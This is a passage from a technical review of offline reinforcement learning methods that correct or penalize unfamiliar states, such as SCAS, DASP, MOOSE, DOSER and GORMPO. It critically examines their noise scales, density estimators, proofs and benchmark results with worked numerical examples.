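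With the same six states as before (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0) and σ = 0.1, noise moves the state 0.2 to a point between 0 and 0.4 about 95% of the time, so the "unfamiliar" state usually lies inside the cluster. The point 1.2, in the middle of the gap, is eight standard deviations from the nearest stored state, so training almost never reaches it. The noise covers the data and a narrow margin around them, and σ sets the width of that margin.

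In SCAS, Mao and colleagues set σ, the standard deviation of the noise, to 0.003. On most datasets they also rescale each coordinate to a standard deviation of 1, so the noise is 0.3% of that. If states had 17 independent Gaussian coordinates, this noise would lower the average log density by 17 · 0.003²/2, or about 0.00008 nats. The log density of stored states would have a standard deviation of 2.9, so the drop is too small for any detector to tell the perturbed states from the stored ones.

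The same noise can matter if the data lie near a surface. Suppose the states spread widely in two directions but have a standard deviation of only 0.003 in the other 15. Noise with σ = 0.003 then doubles the variance in those 15 directions and lowers the average log density by 7.5 nats, which is easy to detect. Whether ŝ is unfamiliar therefore depends on how much the data vary in their narrowest directions, and none of the four methods measures this.

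Mao and colleagues acknowledge that many perturbed states are close or nearly identical to the originals, and use this to explain why SCAS also discourages unusual actions in familiar states. The explanation is plausible, but it implies that much of the correction training takes place in familiar states.

Mao and colleagues also varied σ on four AntMaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze. Values of 0.001 and 0.01 worked best. With σ = 1, performance dropped sharply on all four tasks, which they attribute to a corrupted learning signal. One likely reason is that a single action cannot undo such a large displacement, so the training target is unreachable.

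Scores were also lower without noise. Mao and colleagues conclude that without noise the policy stays near the data but recovers less reliably after leaving it. However, these scores come from the ordinary tasks, where the agent is not pushed. A little noise may instead raise scores by making the policy smoother between stored states. Comparing σ = 0 with σ = 0.003 after a push would separate the two explanations.

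### SDC and maximum mean discrepancy

Zhang and colleagues published SDC in 2022. According to Mao and colleagues, it first trains two models on the dataset. A dynamics model M(s′|s, a) predicts the next state from the current state and action. A transition model N(s′|s) predicts the next state from the current state alone, averaging over the actions the behavior policy took in that state.

The transition model is a conditional VAE, a VAE that also receives s as an input. It pools similar states and can generate many plausible successors for each state, whereas a lookup in the dataset would usually find only one.

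SDC then trains the policy to minimize

MMD(M(·|ŝ, π(·|ŝ)), N(·|s)),

so that acting from the perturbed state gives the same distribution of next states as the data show after the original state. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference between two distributions from samples alone, without estimating either density. With x and x′ drawn from the policy's outcomes, y and y′ from the transition model, and a kernel k that measures similarity,

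MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Suppose the recorded next states are 0 and 1, each half the time, because the behavior policy went around an obstacle on either side. With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.2, a policy that always ends at 0.5 has an MMD² of 1.41, compared with 0.5 for a policy that always ends at 0 and 0 for one that ends at 0 and 1 equally often. MMD thus penalizes the policy that ends at 0.5 the most, even though its mean next state matches the data.

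MMD is closely related to a kernel density estimate. If the policy always leads to a single point x, only the last term depends on x, and it is proportional to the kernel density of the generated next states at x. Minimizing MMD therefore maximizes that density. MMD also has the same weakness as the density estimate far from the data. With this kernel, any outcome far from both 0 and 1 has an MMD² of about 1.5, so the gradient of the loss there is almost zero.

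This density is conditional on s, so it measures how common an outcome is after s rather than whether the dataset covers it. A stumbling robot might recover best by putting the other foot forward. The resulting posture could be common in the data, but SDC would still penalize that posture if it rarely followed s.

### OSR and inverse dynamics

OSR trains an inverse dynamics model instead of predicting next states. The model, also a conditional VAE, takes a state and the state that followed it and returns a distribution over the actions that could connect them. The policy's actions at ŝ must then match those the model predicts for getting from ŝ to the recorded next state s′.

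In a task where each action is added to a point's position, a recorded step from 0.30 to 0.40 has action 0.10. If noise moves the starting point to 0.25, the inverse model should output 0.15 to reach 0.40. But if the behavior policy never took a step longer than 0.12, the dataset contains no example of that action, and the model has to extrapolate.

Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same kind of model in a related method, C-CQL. Instead of constraining the policy directly, C-CQL raises the Q-values of the proposed actions and lowers those of the policy's own. They write the inverse model with Bayes' theorem as

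I(a|s, s′) = β(a|s) P(s′|s, a) / P(s′|s, β),

where the denominator is the probability that the behavior policy β moves from s to s′. If the behavior policy could never make that move, the denominator is zero and the formula has no value. Their analysis avoids this by assuming that the behavior policy can move from any state to any other with positive probability. Under that assumption, every state lies in the support of the data, so no state is OOD in the strict sense.

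C-CQL is meant for agents that act on noisy observations, which is a different problem from being in an unfamiliar state. Suppose a sensor reads 0.25. If the point is really at 0.30, the correct action is still 0.10, but if a push has moved the point to 0.25, the correct action is 0.15. A method trained to correct for pushes will overcorrect for sensor errors.

### SCAS and the value of the next state

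A correction that treats all recorded states alike can lead the agent back to bad ones. SCAS therefore replaces N with a distribution that favors valuable next states,

N*(s′|s) = exp(αV(s′)) · N(s′|s) / Z(s),

where V is the estimated value of a state, α sets how strongly value counts, and Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. A state with N = 0 still has N* = 0, so the target never leaves the recorded successors. With α = 5, the setting in Mao and colleagues' main experiments, a next state worth 0.2 more gets e, or 2.7, times the weight.

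The policy minimizes the KL divergence from N* to the distribution of next states that M predicts at ŝ. This is equivalent to maximizing a weighted log-likelihood of the recorded next state,

E[exp(αV(s′)) / Z(s) · log M(s′|ŝ, π(ŝ))].

The recorded pairs (s, s′) are already samples from N, so SCAS needs no conditional VAE. Because Z(s) is hard to estimate, Mao and colleagues replace it with exp(αV(s)), which makes the weight exp(α(V(s′) − V(s))). They cap this weight at 50.

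In practice, M predicts a single next state, and the log-likelihood becomes the negative squared distance between that prediction and s′. (The paper omits the minus sign, although the policy maximizes the expression.) SCAS is therefore close to a nearest-neighbor method that uses only one neighbor, the successor of the original state before noise was added.

Squared distance handles the obstacle example badly. If the next states 0 and 1 are equally common and equally valuable, the single outcome with the smallest average squared distance is 0.5, where the obstacle is. With α = 5, the best outcome moves to 0.73 if state 1 is more valuable by 0.2, and reaches 0.99 only if the difference is about 1. Mao and colleagues prove that the ideal policy uses only actions that the behavior policy could have taken, but their proof covers finite sets of states and actions and allows random policies. The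 policy they train is deterministic, so it cannot split its outcomes between the two sides of the obstacle.

SCAS also relies on the dynamics model at perturbed states with new actions, where the model may have no nearby training data. Mao and colleagues ran SCAS with dynamics models from different stages of training. Returns rose with the model's accuracy, then leveled off, but they measured that accuracy on recorded transitions, not on transitions from perturbed states.

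### DASP and the density of the next state

DASP, the method of Jiang and colleagues, replaces the recorded successor with a density. From ŝ, the policy should choose the action that maximizes the expected log density of the next state,

E[log d(s′)],

where d is the state distribution of the behavior policy. Any well-covered state is then acceptable, whether or not it usually follows s. The current state ŝ still comes from Gaussian noise, and DASP computes no density for it.

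To estimate log d(s′), Jiang and colleagues train a VAE with two encoders and one decoder. The encoder q₁(z|s′) takes the next state itself. The encoder q₂(z|s, a) takes the state and action that led to it, so it has to predict the code of a state it has not received. The decoder P(s′|z) turns either code into a next state, and q₂ followed by the decoder therefore serves as the dynamics model. Training maximizes

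E_q₁[log P(s′|z)] − KL(q₂(z|s, a) ‖ p(z)) − KL(q₁(z|s′) ‖ q₂(z|s, a)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second keeps the predicted codes close to a standard Gaussian p(z), and the third keeps the two encoders' outputs close to each other. An ordinary ELBO for s′ would replace the last two terms with a single penalty, KL(q₁ ‖ p).

Jiang and colleagues prove that their expression is a lower bound on the expected log density, but only if q₂ equals the average of q₁ over the possible next states. Training does not enforce this condition and can reward breaking it. Suppose the environment is deterministic, the code has one coordinate, all distributions have a standard deviation of 1, and q₁ is centered at 3. The condition then requires q₂ to be centered at 3 too, which gives a total penalty of 4.5 nats. Moving q₂ to 1.5 reduces the penalty to 1.125 + 1.125 = 2.25 nats, so the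 expression is 2.25 nats higher than the ordinary ELBO and may exceed the true log density.

The score also works differently when DASP uses it to train the policy, because the next state is then a prediction from q₂ and the decoder. The implemented reconstruction term compares this prediction with another output of the same q₂ and decoder, so the difference can be small even in an unfamiliar state. The score then depends mostly on how far the code is from the center of p(z) and how much the encoders disagree. As with any VAE, states in an empty region between two clusters may have codes near the center.

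DASP clips the score at a threshold τ, so the policy has no reason to seek the densest states once the next state is dense enough. This is a sensible guard against the agent lingering where the data are most plentiful. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that far from the data, every action leads to an uncertain state and the guidance becomes no better than a random walk.

They also tested the score itself. Starting from stored states, they compared actions from a well-trained policy with random actions and averaged the exponential of the score. (The policy objective as printed maximizes an expression that the paper elsewhere minimizes as a loss, but the results below fit a score that is higher for familiar outcomes.)

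| Robot | Trained actions | Random actions |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Hopper | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Walker2d | 0.44 | 0.27 |

When the true simulator supplied the next states, the numbers were similar. The averages differ in the right direction, but they do not show how much the two sets of scores overlap. It is also unclear whether a low score reflects an unfamiliar next state or an unusual action. One random action from a familiar state moves a robot only slightly, so the next state may still be familiar. q₂ also takes the action as an input, so an unusual action could lower the score whatever state it leads to.

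### Climbing a density in *Back to the Manifold*

Reichlin and colleagues train a real two-armed robot by behavior cloning, which means it learns to copy the actions recorded in human demonstrations, without any reward. The robot's state is a camera image, and its actions move the gripper in three dimensions and open or close it.

An encoder E reduces each image to three numbers. Training makes moves in this space equal to the robot's actions by minimizing

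‖E(s′) − E(s) − a‖².

If an action moves the gripper 2 cm to the left, the code should also move 2 cm to the left. The code therefore tracks the gripper's position, up to a fixed offset. Reichlin and colleagues trained the encoder on six separate trajectories, 1,741 steps in all, in which the gripper moved around the workspace and touched the object.

The density estimator is a mixture density network, a neural network that outputs the means, variances and weights of several Gaussians. Their weighted sum, ρ(z), is the density of demonstrated gripper positions. The network receives the first image of the trial and whether the gripper is open or closed, because the familiar positions depend on where the object lies and whether the robot already holds it. It does not receive the current image, because the gripper is visible there and the density would collapse onto the gripper's actual position.

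The recovery action is η∇ρ(z), a step in the direction in which the density rises fastest. No dynamics model is necessary, because a direction in the code space is already an action. The robot combines this action with the cloned one. The cloned action has weight

1 / (1 + exp(−(ρ(z) + ε)/τ)),

and the recovery action gets the rest. With the published settings, ε = 2 and τ = 0.5, this weight is never below 0.98, since a density cannot be negative. The offset probably has the opposite sign in the code. The weight of the cloned action would then be 2% at zero density, 50% at a density of 2 and 98% at a density of 4.

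Following the gradient of ρ instead of log ρ limits how far from familiar states recovery can begin. For a single Gaussian, the gradient of ρ is 18 times smaller at three standard deviations from the mean than at one, and more than 30,000 times smaller at five. A gripper that far out would get almost no recovery action and only 2% of the cloned action, so it would hardly move. The gradient of log ρ would grow with distance.

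The estimator also leaves out speed and direction of travel, so a gripper at a familiar position counts as familiar even if it is moving the wrong way. The density is highest where the demonstrators spent the most time, which may be where they paused rather than where recovery is safest.

### Returns on standard datasets

D4RL, a standard collection of offline reinforcement learning datasets, scores a policy as 0 if it earns as much as a random policy and 100 if it earns as much as an expert. In Mao and colleagues' experiments on twelve datasets from simulated hopping, walking and running robots, the total scores were 810.1 for SCAS, 714.6 for SDC and 606.7 for OSR. The four Hopper datasets account for 83 points of SCAS's 95-point lead over SDC, and the two methods were close on most of the others. On six AntMaze datasets, the totals were 410.8 for SCAS, 289.2 for SDC and 185.2 for OSR.

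SDC, OSR and SCAS all add Gaussian noise to the current state. They differ in the target for the next state and in how they restrain overestimated Q-values, but these differences reveal little about familiarity. Unlike SCAS, SDC and OSR depend on conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of actions missing from the data. Without CQL, their Q-values diverged early in training.

Much of SCAS's gain seems to come from its preference for valuable next states. Returns were clearly lower with α = 0, which removes that preference. When Mao and colleagues removed the ordinary term that maximizes Q and kept only the correction term, the policy still did well on most tasks. The correction term must therefore move the policy toward valuable states as well as familiar ones.

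Jiang and colleagues report an average score of 89.0 for DASP on fifteen robot datasets, compared with 86.2 for OSR-10 (probably OSR with ten Q-networks), 76.3 for SCAS and 70.2 for SDC. On AntMaze, DASP scores 68.6 and SCAS 68.5. DASP uses ten Q-networks and settings chosen for each robot, whereas SCAS uses four Q-networks and the same settings for every dataset.

Papers also report conflicting scores for the older methods. On the Hopper medium-replay dataset, SDC scores 48.2 in the DASP paper but 94.8 in Mao and colleagues' rerun. Jiang, Yao and Tan also list 48.2 for SDC, next to 48.6 for CQL, but the DASP paper lists 88.7 for CQL. The DASP paper is therefore probably comparing an SDC score from an earlier release of the datasets with results from a later one.

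A fairer comparison for DASP is RORL, the method whose code Jiang and colleagues extended. RORL averages 85.7, which is 3.3 points below DASP. Jiang and colleagues varied the weight of the density term on the medium datasets, which come from partly trained policies. With a weight of 0.01, DASP scored 66.0 on HalfCheetah, 104.8 on Hopper and 101.6 on Walker2d, almost the same as RORL. The best weights gave 70.4, 108.6 and 108.6. The density term seems to help, but RORL achieves most of the score without it.

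### Recovery from disturbances

Tests that disturb the agent are closer to what these methods are designed for. Jiang and colleagues applied external forces to simulated robots controlled by policies trained on the medium datasets. The table gives the scores under the largest forces, with the loss relative to each method's undisturbed score in parentheses. The losses shown for DASP are slightly larger than those printed in the paper, which do not match DASP's undisturbed scores.

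| Robot | RORL | SDC | OSR-10 | DASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 35.4 (47%) | 34.0 (28%) | 50.8 (24%) | 54.6 (22%) |
| Hopper | 82.1 (22%) | 75.5 (17%) | 94.7 (10%) | 89.5 (18%) |
| Walker2d | 71.8 (30%) | 65.3 (20%) | 88.6 (13%) | 89.1 (18%) |

DASP lost less of its score than RORL on all three robots, which is good evidence that correction training helps after a push. The evidence that the state density helps is weaker, because OSR-10 doesn't use one and still lost a smaller share of its score than DASP on two robots.

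A force changes positions and velocities together, in ways the robot's mechanics allow, whereas Gaussian noise changes each coordinate independently. Both can vary in size, however, and for the push tests Jiang and colleagues raised the training noise scale σ above its value in the standard tests, from 0.001 to 0.05 for HalfCheetah and from 0.01 to 0.07 for Walker2d. They left it at 0.005 for Hopper. This suggests that the right noise scale depends on the size of the expected disturbance, which a designer may not know in advance.

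Mao and colleagues instead disturbed the actions, adding Gaussian noise of magnitude 0.5 for a varying number of steps per episode. SCAS had higher returns than SDC, CQL and TD3+BC (which combines Q-learning with imitation) at every level of disturbance, and its returns fell less. This test differs more from the training noise, but Mao and colleagues did not measure how far the disturbed robots moved from the data, so some may have stayed within it.

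They also drew 50,000 states each from the HalfCheetah medium-expert dataset and from undisturbed runs of SCAS, CQL and TD3+BC, and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for visualizing high-dimensional data. Almost all the SCAS states lay within the region of the dataset states, while CQL and TD3+BC also visited separate regions of very low value. The plot suggests that SCAS stays closer to the dataset, but t-SNE does not preserve distances or densities. Nearest-neighbor distances for the same states would have been a more direct measure.

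A maze experiment by Mao and colleagues comes closest to testing recovery from states that are certainly unfamiliar. A point robot has to reach the position (2, 3) on an open map 3 units wide and 5 long. They removed every transition with a state in one 1.5-by-2.5-unit corner, then started the robot there. SCAS left the corner after 22.8 steps on average and scored 571.9. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which uses only recorded actions to estimate values, took 37.7 steps and scored 335.0, with much more variation between training runs.

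The center of the removed area is 0.75 units from the nearest remaining data, hundreds of times the scale of the training noise. SCAS therefore never trained near most of the starting states, and its success there depends on how the network generalizes. But the goal lies outside the removed area, so a policy that just heads for the goal would also leave the area. Testing with a goal inside the area, or with a version of SCAS trained without noise, would help distinguish recovery from ordinary navigation.

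After 120 demonstrations, Reichlin and colleagues tested a real robot on grasping a small plastic cylinder and dropping it into a larger one. In one variant, they paired each training image with the action from a neighboring time step. In another, they moved the gripper in a random direction at the start of the trial.

| Test | Grasp, cloning alone | Grasp, with recovery | Drop, cloning alone | Drop, with recovery |
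|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25% | 70% | 25% | 55% |
| Shifted actions | 0% | 70% | 0% | 50% |
| Displaced gripper | 30% | 100% | 10% | 70% |

The standard test had 20 trials per policy, with 11 completed drops against 5. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. The result for the displaced gripper is more convincing. Reichlin and colleagues placed the object where the cloned policy normally succeeds, so the failures probably come from the displacement. The result also did not depend on matching noise during training, since the method uses none.

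The shifted-action test suggests that the density helps guide the gripper through the task as well as detect unfamiliar states. The cloned policy never completed the task by itself, but the combined policy completed it half the time. The density depends on the object's position and is high along the demonstrated path, so moving toward higher density can bring the gripper closer to the object even when the cloned actions are poor. Reichlin and colleagues tried no other density estimator and no version that used the density only to detect unfamiliar states, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from detection and how much from guidance. On a second task, pushing the cylinder toward the target, recovery raised the success rate only from 20% to 25%.

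## Offline training experiments that penalize low density or large distance

State-correction methods train the policy to return from perturbed states. Other methods penalize unfamiliar states or actions during training so that the policy learns to avoid them. Because these methods compute an explicit familiarity score, their results can help show whether a better score leads to a better policy. They can use the score in the reward, the value function or the policy's objective. The table compares Liu and colleagues' density filter with six later methods: MOOSE, PessORL, DOGE, PRDC, DOSER and GORMPO.

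| Method | What it scores | Score | Where the score enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' filter | State-action pair | Estimated joint density | Bellman update |
| MOOSE | Imagined state-action pairs | VAE reconstruction error | Policy objective |
| PessORL | State | Disagreement among dynamics models | Value function loss |
| DOGE | Action in a recorded state | Learned distance to recorded actions | Constraint on the policy |
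| PRDC | Recorded state with the policy's action | Distance to the nearest stored pair | Policy objective |
| DOSER | Action given the state, and predicted next state | Denoising error | Value function loss |
| GORMPO | Predicted next state with the action | Log density or a bound on it | Reward of imagined transitions |

### Early filters and penalties

Liu and colleagues' filter sets the value of the next state-action pair to zero in the Bellman update if the pair falls below the density threshold. With a reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and Q(s′, a′) = 50, the target is 50.5 for a pair that passes and 1 for a pair that fails. The filter needs no penalty weight, but zero is a pessimistic value only if rewards are never negative. In a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, zero is the best possible value, so the filter would steer the policy toward unfamiliar pairs.

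Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2020), in *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduce MOOSE, which has no value function. It trains several dynamics models, lets the policy act inside them from recorded starting states, and adds up the predicted rewards. A VAE trained on recorded state-action pairs supplies a reconstruction error at every imagined step. The policy minimizes

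−λR + (1 − λ)P,

where R is the predicted return, P is the sum of the reconstruction errors, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a policy with R = 10 and P = 2 has a loss of −4, which beats the loss of −3 for a policy with R = 12 and P = 6. Because P covers the whole imagined trajectory, even a common action becomes costly if it leads somewhere unfamiliar several steps later.

MOOSE assumes that dynamics models are more accurate where the data are dense. Swazinna and colleagues describe the prediction error as a Gaussian with variance −log p(s, a). This can't be exactly right, because a density above 1 would make the variance negative. The argument still holds if the error shrinks as density rises, but that isn't always the case. A hopping robot's foot hits the ground on every hop, so contact is common in the data but hard to predict. Free flight is easy to predict even at an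 unusual height. MOOSE also uses only the reconstruction term of the ELBO, so it can miss states that lie far from the data along a direction in which the data vary.

MOOSE performs well even by a demanding measure, the 10th percentile of returns over the last part of ten training runs. Swazinna and colleagues chose this measure because nobody can reliably pick out the best policy without access to the environment. They trained on data from an expert whose actions they had made very noisy. MOOSE reached 147.2 on Hopper and 113.7 on Walker2d, compared with 134.0 and 91.9 for the best methods without a dynamics model. Two of those methods did slightly better than MOOSE on a swimming robot. MOOSE also had the best result on 14 of 16 datasets from an industrial-control simulation. However, these comparisons don't separate the effect of the VAE penalty from that of the dynamics models.

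PessORL, the method of Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, scores the state alone. It trains several dynamics models and measures the variance of their predictions for the policy's actions, on the assumption that the models disagree most where they have little data. To the CQL loss it adds

ε · (log Σ ζ(s) exp V(s) − average of V over recorded states),

where ζ(s) is a sampled state's share of the total disagreement and ε is a weight. Minimizing this term lowers the values of states with high disagreement and raises the values of recorded states.

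The downward push on a state is proportional to its disagreement ζ(s) times the exponential of its value V(s), so differences in value easily outweigh differences in disagreement. A state with nine times the disagreement of another gets the same push if its value is only 2.2 (log 9) lower. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the disagreement then has to be accurate only where values are high. But if values range over tens or hundreds, the first term mostly lowers the values of the highest-valued states, whether or not they are familiar.

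On 16 locomotion datasets, PessORL averages 61.6 and CQL 55.1. PessORL scores higher on 15 of them, though many of the differences are within the variation between training runs. A maze experiment tests unfamiliar states more directly, because every demonstration starts at the same point but the trained agent starts at random positions. PessORL had the highest returns there, and disagreement was generally high where the data were sparse. Li and colleagues caution that disagreement may be less precise in high-dimensional spaces. Wang and colleagues found that even in a one-dimensional navigation task, an ensemble often classified unfamiliar state-action pairs as familiar.

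### Distances to recorded actions

*When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (2022) introduces DOGE, which trains a network g(s, â) to predict the distance from randomly drawn actions â to the action a recorded in state s. The network learns the average distance from â to the actions recorded in similar states, and a constraint keeps this average low for the policy's actions. If the recorded actions are −1 and 1, equally often, the average distance is 1 for every action between them, so DOGE accepts the whole interval. It does so by design, on the assumption that networks generalize well between recorded points and poorly beyond them. But if the two recorded actions steer left and right around an obstacle, DOGE also accepts the action 0, which steers into the obstacle.

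PRDC, from *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), penalizes the distance from the pair (s, π(s)) to its nearest neighbor in the dataset, with the state coordinates multiplied by a factor β. For example, say the policy proposes action 0.8 in state 0.2. The dataset has action 0 for that state and action 0.8 for a nearby state, 0.3. With β = 2, the record for state 0.3 is nearest, at a distance of 0.2, so the penalty is small. With β = 10, that record is 1.0 away, and the record for state 0.2 is nearest, at a distance of 0.8. A large β therefore turns PRDC into ordinary imitation, because the penalty pulls the policy toward the action recorded for the same state.

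Averaging over several neighbors did not improve PRDC's results. A likely reason is that the average distance does not favor any one of several conflicting actions. In the example with actions −1 and 1, the average distance is constant between them, but minimizing the distance to the nearest neighbor moves the policy toward one or the other.

Neither DOGE nor PRDC tests whether a state is familiar, because during training the state always comes from the dataset. The same is true of methods such as SPOT and CPED, which use the density of actions given the state.

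### DOSER's two tests

DOSER trains one diffusion model on actions given the state and another on states. For each model, it checks only whether the denoising error exceeds a threshold, not by how much. Each threshold is set at a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data.

In each training step, DOSER's policy proposes an action in a recorded state. If the action fails the familiarity test, a dynamics model predicts the next state. DOSER also draws ten actions from the model of the behavior policy and predicts the state that follows the one with the highest Q-value, a\*. It treats the unfamiliar action as harmful if the action's predicted next state is unfamiliar or has a lower value than the predicted state after a\*. Training pulls a harmful action's Q-value toward the lowest possible value, R_min/(1 − γ), which is −100 if the worst reward is −1 and γ = 0.99.

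An unfamiliar action that passes both checks counts as beneficial. Its Q-value moves toward

η · (Q(s, a\*) + V(s′) − V(s′\*)),

where s′ and s′\* are the predicted next states after the unfamiliar action and after a\*, and η is a factor below 1. If a\* is worth 50 and the unfamiliar action leads to a state worth 2 more, the target is 52η. With η = 0.99 this is 51.5, so the policy should prefer the unfamiliar action.

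The state test depends on predictions for actions that rarely or never appear in the dynamics model's training data. A model trained only on recorded transitions may predict a familiar-looking next state even if the real outcome would be unfamiliar. GORMPO has the same problem because it also scores predicted states.

On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, with four training runs on each, DOSER averages 93.2. The best earlier methods in the comparison, A2PR and SVR, average 93.0 and 91.4. DOSER's ablation gives a better idea of what its scores contribute:

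- A version that penalizes all unfamiliar actions equally averages 91.6.
- A version that penalizes only harmful actions averages 92.1.
- The full method, which also raises the values of beneficial actions, averages 93.2.

The first version doesn't score states, so most of DOSER's performance doesn't depend on its state test. The second adds both the state test and the value comparison, so state familiarity alone may not explain its half-point gain.

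Wang and colleagues also replaced the diffusion model of actions with a conditional VAE, keeping only the uniform penalty. The diffusion version did better on every dataset, which is some evidence that a better detector of unfamiliar actions helps. However, the datasets don't label which actions are unfamiliar, so the comparison probably relies on returns rather than a separate measure of detection. The best threshold also depended on the data. Narrow datasets needed a lower percentile, which classifies more actions as unfamiliar, and varied datasets needed a higher one.

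### GORMPO's penalty

GORMPO is the most useful of these methods for studying familiarity scores because Tumay and colleagues test five density estimators with the same penalty and measure both detection and returns. They add the penalty to MBPO and MOBILE, two existing methods that generate extra training data with a learned dynamics model. MBPO has no penalty for unfamiliar predictions, while MOBILE already lowers values where several dynamics models disagree.

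In both cases, the dynamics model predicts a next state ŝ′ and a reward r̂. GORMPO stores the imagined transition with the reward

r̂ − λ · tanh(max(τ − log p(ŝ′, a), 0)),

where p is the estimated density, λ is the penalty weight and τ is the 1st percentile of log p on validation data. Suppose τ = −10, λ = 0.5 and the predicted reward is 3. With a log density of −9 there is no penalty. At −10.5 the reward falls to 2.77, at −12 to 2.52, and at −1,000 to 2.50.

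The tanh function limits the penalty to λ, which matters because the estimators' log densities differ so much in scale. It also makes the penalty almost constant from about 3 nats below the threshold. A transition at −1,000 gets about the same penalty as one at −14, so the penalty does almost nothing to steer the policy back toward the data once it is far away.

Like any joint density, p does not distinguish an unfamiliar state from an unusual action. It also does not depend on the state in which the agent took the action. Tumay and colleagues acknowledge that the same next state and action may follow from different previous states. They treat the density as a proxy for coverage rather than a measure of the dynamics model's accuracy.

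The experiments use medium-expert datasets from D4RL, which mix data from a partly trained policy and an expert. Tumay and colleagues made them sparser by removing 22% to 27.5% of the records, chosen by reward and size of action, not by state. Some states in the removed records may still have close neighbors in the remaining data, so the removal does not necessarily make them unfamiliar.

### The detection test

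To measure how well a density estimator detects altered data, Tumay and colleagues took five trajectories from each dataset and made a copy of each with Gaussian noise added to every state and action. The noise has a nonzero mean μ, so on average it shifts every coordinate in the same direction. The estimator should accept the originals and reject the copies, which gets easier as μ grows.

RealNVP detected the shifted data best on Hopper and Walker2d, and the VAE did best on HalfCheetah. The diffusion model had the lowest AUROC because its likelihoods for original and shifted data were almost the same. The kernel estimate had a high AUROC but an accuracy near chance because its threshold was badly placed. The continuous flow rejected nearly all the shifted data but also about half of the original data. A threshold at the 1st percentile should reject only about 1% of familiar data, so the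 five trajectories may have differed from the validation data.

A good fit to held-out data did not predict good detection. RealNVP was the better detector, although the continuous flow fit the held-out data far better. On Hopper, the average negative log-likelihood was 258 for RealNVP and −8 for the continuous flow, and these values are comparable because both models compute essentially exact likelihoods.

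The shifted data also differ from the model predictions that the estimators score during training. Adding the same amount to every joint angle and velocity breaks the relations between them. A dynamics model's errors are more likely to produce plausible postures that the robot would not actually reach, or would reach at a different speed. Tumay and colleagues say they used shifted data because it is difficult to run a controlled test on the model's predictions.

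### Returns over three training runs

The table gives average returns with MOBILE as the base method, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

| Density estimator | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| None (MOBILE alone) | 95.2 ± 24.5 | 116.0 ± 2.4 |
| Kernel estimate | 95.2 ± 30.0 | 117.0 ± 1.3 |
| VAE | 113.0 ± 0.5 | 117.0 ± 4.3 |
| RealNVP | 95.5 ± 29.8 | 118.0 ± 2.7 |
| Diffusion model | 113.0 ± 0.6 | 117.0 ± 4.5 |
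| Continuous flow | 112.9 ± 0.6 | 49.2 ± 40.7 |

On Hopper, the best detector, RealNVP, hardly improved on MOBILE, while the worst, the diffusion model, gained almost 18 points. This difference could come down to a single training run, so it is not strong evidence against the value of good detection. Two runs at 113 and one at 60 would average 95.3, with a standard deviation of 25 (population formula) or 31 (sample formula), which matches the results for MOBILE, the kernel estimate and RealNVP.

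Suppose that a third of all runs fail in this way regardless of the penalty. Any one variant would then have three good runs about 30% of the time, and at least three of the five variants would have three good runs about 16% of the time. The Hopper results are therefore compatible with none of the penalties having an effect, though they don't rule out an effect. Ten runs per variant would make the comparison much more informative.

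On Walker2d, the continuous flow produced the worst policy, reducing the return from 116.0 to 49.2, and its three runs must have varied widely. Tumay and colleagues link this to a fluctuating penalty and to the difficulty of predicting when an episode ends. A poor fit is an unlikely cause, because the flow's negative log-likelihood on held-out data was −18, close to the −21 of RealNVP, which produced the best policy on this robot.

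The penalty had a clearer effect on HalfCheetah with MBPO as the base method. MBPO alone scored 63.7, and the four neural estimators raised this to between 80.3 and 89.9. Even the diffusion model reached 85.7. With MOBILE, the same four estimators scored between 103.0 and 106.0, compared with 104.0 without a density penalty. The density penalty seems to add little on HalfCheetah when the base method already penalizes disagreement among dynamics models.

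A density penalty did not work as a substitute for MOBILE's disagreement penalty on the other two robots, Hopper and Walker2d. With MBPO, no variant scored above 14.1 on Hopper or 10.1 on Walker2d. Tumay and colleagues attribute these failures to accumulated prediction errors and to mistakes about when an episode ends.

### Can a saturated penalty explain the Hopper result?

Tumay and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model did well on Hopper because its very low likelihoods push the tanh function close to 1. Nearly every imagined transition then gets the full penalty, which keeps the policy close to the data. They conclude that the most pessimistic density models can be preferable when the dynamics are uncertain.

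A nearly constant penalty does little to steer the policy toward familiar states, because it barely distinguishes them from unfamiliar ones. If the penalty subtracts λ from every reward in an endless task, every state's value falls by λ/(1 − γ) and the ranking of actions stays the same. In Hopper, episodes end when the robot falls, so a constant penalty also slightly reduces the incentive to stay upright.

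A constant penalty could still help because it applies only to imagined transitions. In the MBPO version, 5% of each training batch consists of recorded transitions, which keep their full reward, so the penalty makes them look better than imagined ones. Subtracting λ from every imagined reward would have the same effect without a density estimator. Tumay and colleagues varied λ and tried a linear penalty, but they didn't include this control.

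Other results also count against the explanation:

- The curves that show the penalty during training come from runs with MBPO, in which the diffusion variant scored only 14.1 on Hopper. They do not show what the penalty did in the successful runs with MOBILE.
- The VAE and the continuous flow did equally well on Hopper, so the result doesn't depend on the diffusion model's unusual likelihoods.
- On the standard Hopper medium dataset, the diffusion variant was the worst of those tested, with 93.6 compared with 107.0 for MOBILE alone. If pessimism helped with Hopper's uncertain dynamics, it should have helped here too.

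### The performance guarantee

Tumay and colleagues prove a lower bound on the policy's true return:

true return ≥ penalized return in the model − (γcε_approx + λε_density + ε_reward)/(1 − γ).

Here c is the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, ε_reward bounds the error in predicted rewards, and ε_density bounds the error in log density. The term ε_approx is the part of the dynamics model's error that remains even where the data are dense.

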